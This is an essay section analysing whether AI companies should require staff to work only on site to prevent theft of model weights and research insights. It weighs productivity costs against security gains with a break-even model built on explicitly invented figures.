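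## Is the reduction in risk worth the lost productivity?

An on-site-only rule is worth having if the harm from the thefts it prevents would exceed the loss from the work it delays. Nobody has measured either amount well at an AI company, but a break-even calculation can show which unknowns matter most. It suggests that a rule for the few people who can copy model weights is worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions, while a rule for all research staff is worthwhile only if much of the risk comes through remote access or a theft would do enormous harm.

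### What an on-site-only rule costs

Many of the burdens of strict security have little to do with where people work. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a staff member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists waiting for approvals, limits on exporting experimental results, and having fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. A company with well-run remote access already bears much of this, so only the additional productivity lost by ending remote access counts against an on-site-only rule.

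That extra cost is clearest when a training run fails at night. Precision Federal's *Classified AI above Secret*, a guide by a government contractor, warns that developers in a SCIF cannot debug from home or collaborate on code over Zoom. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the operating rules, even when systems are down. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. If it stops and an engineer has to drive an hour to the site, the company loses about $200,000 in idle chip time.

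A company would do better to keep engineers on site overnight. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, or ten if two must always be present. At $1 million each, ten engineers cost $10 million a year, a small sum for a company that spends billions on research.

Slower tools affect more people. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, data from outside waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, and people review what the software flags. Large transfers between Weight Enclaves have to go by encrypted drive, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day. These drawbacks come from isolating the network, so they count against the on-site-only rule only if the company would otherwise have left the network connected.

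From ISL4 up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also bar outside AI coding assistants from sensitive work. Most software companies would find that painful, and more so as the assistants improve. An AI company can run its own models inside the closed network, though it has to set aside chips for them.

The lost research could cost more than the secure rooms. Precision Federal estimates that a small SCIF, with two or three workstations and a conference room, costs $250,000 to $750,000 to build and $50,000 to $150,000 a year to run. At those prices, desks for 1,000 researchers would cost roughly $80 million to $375 million to build and $17 million to $75 million a year to run. Larger rooms should be cheaper per desk.

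The rule also limits hiring to people who live near a secure office or will move to be near one. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said top engineers would join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Working in a guarded office in San Francisco would be a much smaller sacrifice. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for chief information security officers, raises the possibility of opening an office for employees who like to work from home.

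Strict vetting could shrink the pool of researchers much further. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally came from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which calls for much stronger security, treats the large number of Chinese nationals at American AI companies as an insider threat. But a company can require on-site work without restricting nationality, so the loss of foreign researchers would result from the vetting.

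Some staff would resign over mandatory on-site work. The organization would have to replace them, and researchers who left would take algorithmic insights to their next employer, perhaps without copying any files.

### How much slower research would get

The best evidence on hybrid work suggests that people who spend some days at home produce about as much and stay longer. In a trial that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2024, 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, either came in every day or worked from home two days a week. The hybrid group resigned a third less often, and its performance reviews were no worse over two years. A 2015 trial at the same company found that call-centre staff became 13% more productive at home, but *Rebuilding Startups* (2026) points out that their tasks were fairly standardized and needed little coordination. Song (2026), in *Remote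 Work*, studied app development, which is closer to AI research, and found that companies that adopted remote work released more major updates and new features per app, partly because they could hire more people with a wider range of skills.

These studies are a better guide to the productivity lost under an attendance rule than under an on-site-only rule, because none of them tested what happens when a company also closes the remote connection, takes away phones and isolates the network.

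There is no well-founded estimate of how much SCIF-like conditions slow AI research. In *Software development challenges with air-gap isolation*, Woepse and Wong (2018) surveyed developers at one company, Analytical Graphics, about working on a network cut off from the outside, which they presented as a way to start quantifying the effect on productivity. The post from Apollo's staff member says that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research "a lot", but gives no figure. Even *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, which argues that SCIFs for outside auditors of AI models could easily be cost-effective, leaves the cost analysis to future work.

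### A break-even test

The rule is worthwhile if p × s × r × V is greater than C. The values in this table are invented to show how the test works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious theft in a given year without the rule | 10% |
| s | Share of that chance that runs through channels the rule closes, such as stolen logins | 40% or 10% |
| r | Fraction of that share the rule removes, since some thieves will find another way in | 60% |
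| V | Loss from a theft | $20 billion |
| C | Yearly cost of the rule | $250 million, or 5% of $5 billion in research |

If s is 40%, the expected gain is 10% × 40% × 60% × $20 billion, or $480 million a year, almost twice the cost. If s is 10%, the gain falls to $120 million, which is less than the cost. The rule breaks even when s is about 21%.

A rough estimate from Verizon's figures is one breach in five, which is almost exactly at that point, but the share for spies could be much higher or lower.

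The next table shows how the answer changes with other invented assumptions.

| Situation | Expected yearly gain | Yearly cost | Does the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s is 40% | $480 million | $250 million | Yes |
| s is 10% | $120 million | $250 million | No |
| s is 40%, but research slows by 10% | $480 million | $500 million | No, by a little |
| s is 40%, but working on site adds one percentage point to the risk of theft | $280 million | $250 million | Yes, by a little |
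| s was 40% before the company tightened remote access | $120 million | $250 million | No |
| s is 10%, and the rule covers only people who can copy the weights | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |
| s is 10%, but V includes $40 billion of harm to the public | $360 million | $250 million | Yes |

The value of p is also a guess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a careful thief would leave no evidence. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reports a strong consensus in an anonymous poll of security professionals that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. If "strong consensus" meant a 50% chance over five years, p would be about 13% a year. If it meant an 80% chance, p would be about 28% a year. The people polled were attending workshops on AI security, where pessimists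 may be overrepresented.

The loss from a theft, V, can by itself determine whether the company-wide rule is worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If a theft cost the company only $500 million, the gain could not exceed $30 million a year, even if every theft came through remote access. With s at 40%, V must exceed about $10.4 billion for the rule to pay for itself. Such a loss is plausible only if the theft destroys a valuable lead over competitors or harms people outside the company.

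For algorithmic insights, V also depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues value the training recipe in their hypothetical example at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing costs. If competitors would have discovered the method within six months, the thief gains a head start of at most half a year. A company with dozens of such secrets could still lose billions if one spy took them all.

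C may be more than 5% of research spending. A company working at 95% of its usual speed needs about 19 extra days to finish a year's work, and a competitor could release a better model in that time.

### Risks that working on site adds

The test so far leaves out any new danger from bringing people together. To include it, let q be the increase in the yearly chance of theft from having more people and conversations in the building. The rule is then worthwhile if (p × s × r × V) − (q × V) is greater than C.

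If q is one percentage point, the extra expected loss is $200 million a year. With s at 40%, the gain drops from $480 million to $280 million, which barely covers the cost. The break-even value of s rises to 37.5%. If q is two percentage points, the rule loses money even with s at 40%.

The extra risk is mostly to insights, which a thief can overhear, and it depends on how people worked before. If researchers already come in four days a week, their conversations happen in the building anyway, so q is close to zero. At a company whose staff are spread across the country, q would be larger, more people would resign, and C would be higher.

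### Who has to come in

An on-site rule reduces productivity much less when it covers fewer people. Nevo told AI Frontiers that RAND's highest security level would not require a whole organisation to work in a SCIF, because most work at an AI company doesn't require reading the full weights of its best model. He accepted that most people would dislike the isolation, but said it would affect only small groups.

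Suppose the people who can copy the weights account for 2% of research spending, or $100 million a year, and an on-site rule for them alone slows their work by 20%, which costs $20 million a year. If half of the 10% risk concerns weights and each theft would still cost $20 billion, the rule is worth its cost if s is above about 3%. The cost could be higher if other researchers have to wait for this group, but at $60 million a year the rule would still break even with s at 10%.

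A company has to limit access before it can apply such a narrow rule. Dean assumed in 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company could interact with the weights in their daily research, far more than the 20 RAND would allow to copy them.

Narrowing the rule is harder for insights. Dean expected about 2,000 people at a leading company to have access to a meaningful part of its most important recent secrets through 2026. He forecast a fall to between 100 and 300 in 2027, as companies restricted access and AI took over more of the research. He also assumed that about 1% of those people would be leaking to a rival state at the peak. At that rate, there would be 20 leakers among 2,000 people and two among 200. Restricting access would therefore remove much of the risk even if people kept working from home.

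Researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it particularly hard to keep the staff of the most sensitive compartments apart, as ISL5 requires. If a company can't keep them apart, it has to choose between an on-site rule that covers most of its researchers and one that leaves many insights exposed.

### When remote access is already well controlled

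An on-site-only rule reduces risk less when a company already has good remote controls. In the example with s at 40%, four of the ten percentage points of yearly risk come through remote access. Suppose hardware keys, locked laptops and limits on outgoing data remove three of those four. Ending remote access can then affect only the last point, so it gains $120 million a year and costs $250 million. Without those controls, the rule would have been worth its cost.

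The result is different if the main threat is a leading state that can defeat most of these controls. If the controls remove only one of the four points, the on-site-only rule still gains $360 million. The rule can also pay if the remaining risk comes mostly from employees photographing secrets at home. A company should therefore install the cheaper controls first, then redo the calculation separately for weights and insights.

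### Harm to people outside the company

A company that weighs only its own losses will protect its models less than the public would want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whoever stole a closed model would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful. If someone used the model to attack hospitals or help build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who never did business with the developer.

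If such harm adds $40 billion to the company's own loss of $20 billion, the gain is $360 million a year even with s at 10%, and the rule pays as long as s is above about 7%. A company that counts only its own $20 billion loss would reject the rule at 10%.

Competition widens this gap. A company that slows down may lose customers to a competitor, but those customers still get a good model, so the country loses much less than the company does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a tragedy of the commons in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his example, security measures that slow research by 10% could put one company at a disadvantage, but the country would be better off if every company accepted them.

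Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It recommends a high security level for models that could automate AI research, despite the cost to innovation, but says that the whole field must adopt that level. For models that are dangerous because they could manipulate people, it cites the cost to innovation as a reason against stronger security.

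Strict security can also harm the public. Apollo's staff member argues in the post that it may slow safety research even more than other AI research, because much safety research consists of testing the most powerful models in many different ways. If so, the test should count some public harm against strict security. The staff member still concludes that companies should accept the slowdown.

### The argument over speed

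RAND's experts disagreed mainly about whether the benefits of the strictest measures justify their costs for a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security is needed and would be expensive. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the discussion included few of the people who would have to work under these measures.

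Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition has already led AI companies to put speed ahead of security. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries, AsiaOne reports. His post describes executives' priorities without arguing that they are good for the country. OpenAI replied to such criticism that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests that at least one company will give up some speed, though it did not end remote access.

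Aschenbrenner goes much further, arguing that protection against a determined state requires all research staff to work from a SCIF, along with isolated data centres, intensive vetting, constant monitoring and government help. Critics say these measures would slow American companies too much. He replies that a country is better off keeping a secure lead at 90% of its current speed than working at full speed and losing its lead to theft.

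That comparison fits his whole programme better than it fits an on-site rule alone. In the example with s at 40%, the rule alone lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 7.6%, so a company that accepted a 10% slowdown for it would still face most of the risk. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is also an illustration, and the true slowdown could be much smaller or larger.

Some of his other observations support a narrower rule. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He also believes AI companies could defend themselves much better against ordinary industrial spying by copying trading firms that protect secrets an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. He reserves the SCIF for when foreign states make AI their top priority.

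Other critics accept that leaks will happen but expect American companies to stay ahead by working faster. Aschenbrenner replies that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make powerful systems safe, while one or two years might be enough. His reply depends on how much of their lead the companies would lose to theft, which nobody knows.

### When to start

A company could prepare now to close remote access but leave it open until the threat justifies closing it. Building the rooms and testing the tools would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the company would avoid most of the lost research in the meantime. Aschenbrenner and the forum post to security chiefs both argue that waiting for an emergency would be worse, because engineers would then have to use whatever the company could set up quickly. The task force behind the standard by Thiergart and colleagues wants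 companies to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to.

This plan protects model weights better than it protects research insights. A company can move a new model into a closed network before the model becomes dangerous or especially valuable. But it can't take back a training method that leaked the year before, which may help a competitor build the next model. Six months is also a long time to wait if a foreign state is already inside the network.

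The on-site rule may become more worthwhile as AI does more of the research. Dean expects companies to need fewer people with access to their secrets, so fewer would have to work on site. A stolen model that can do research would also be worth more to a rival state, which raises V. But each remaining researcher would supervise much more work, so a problem that had to wait until one of them reached the building would delay more of it.
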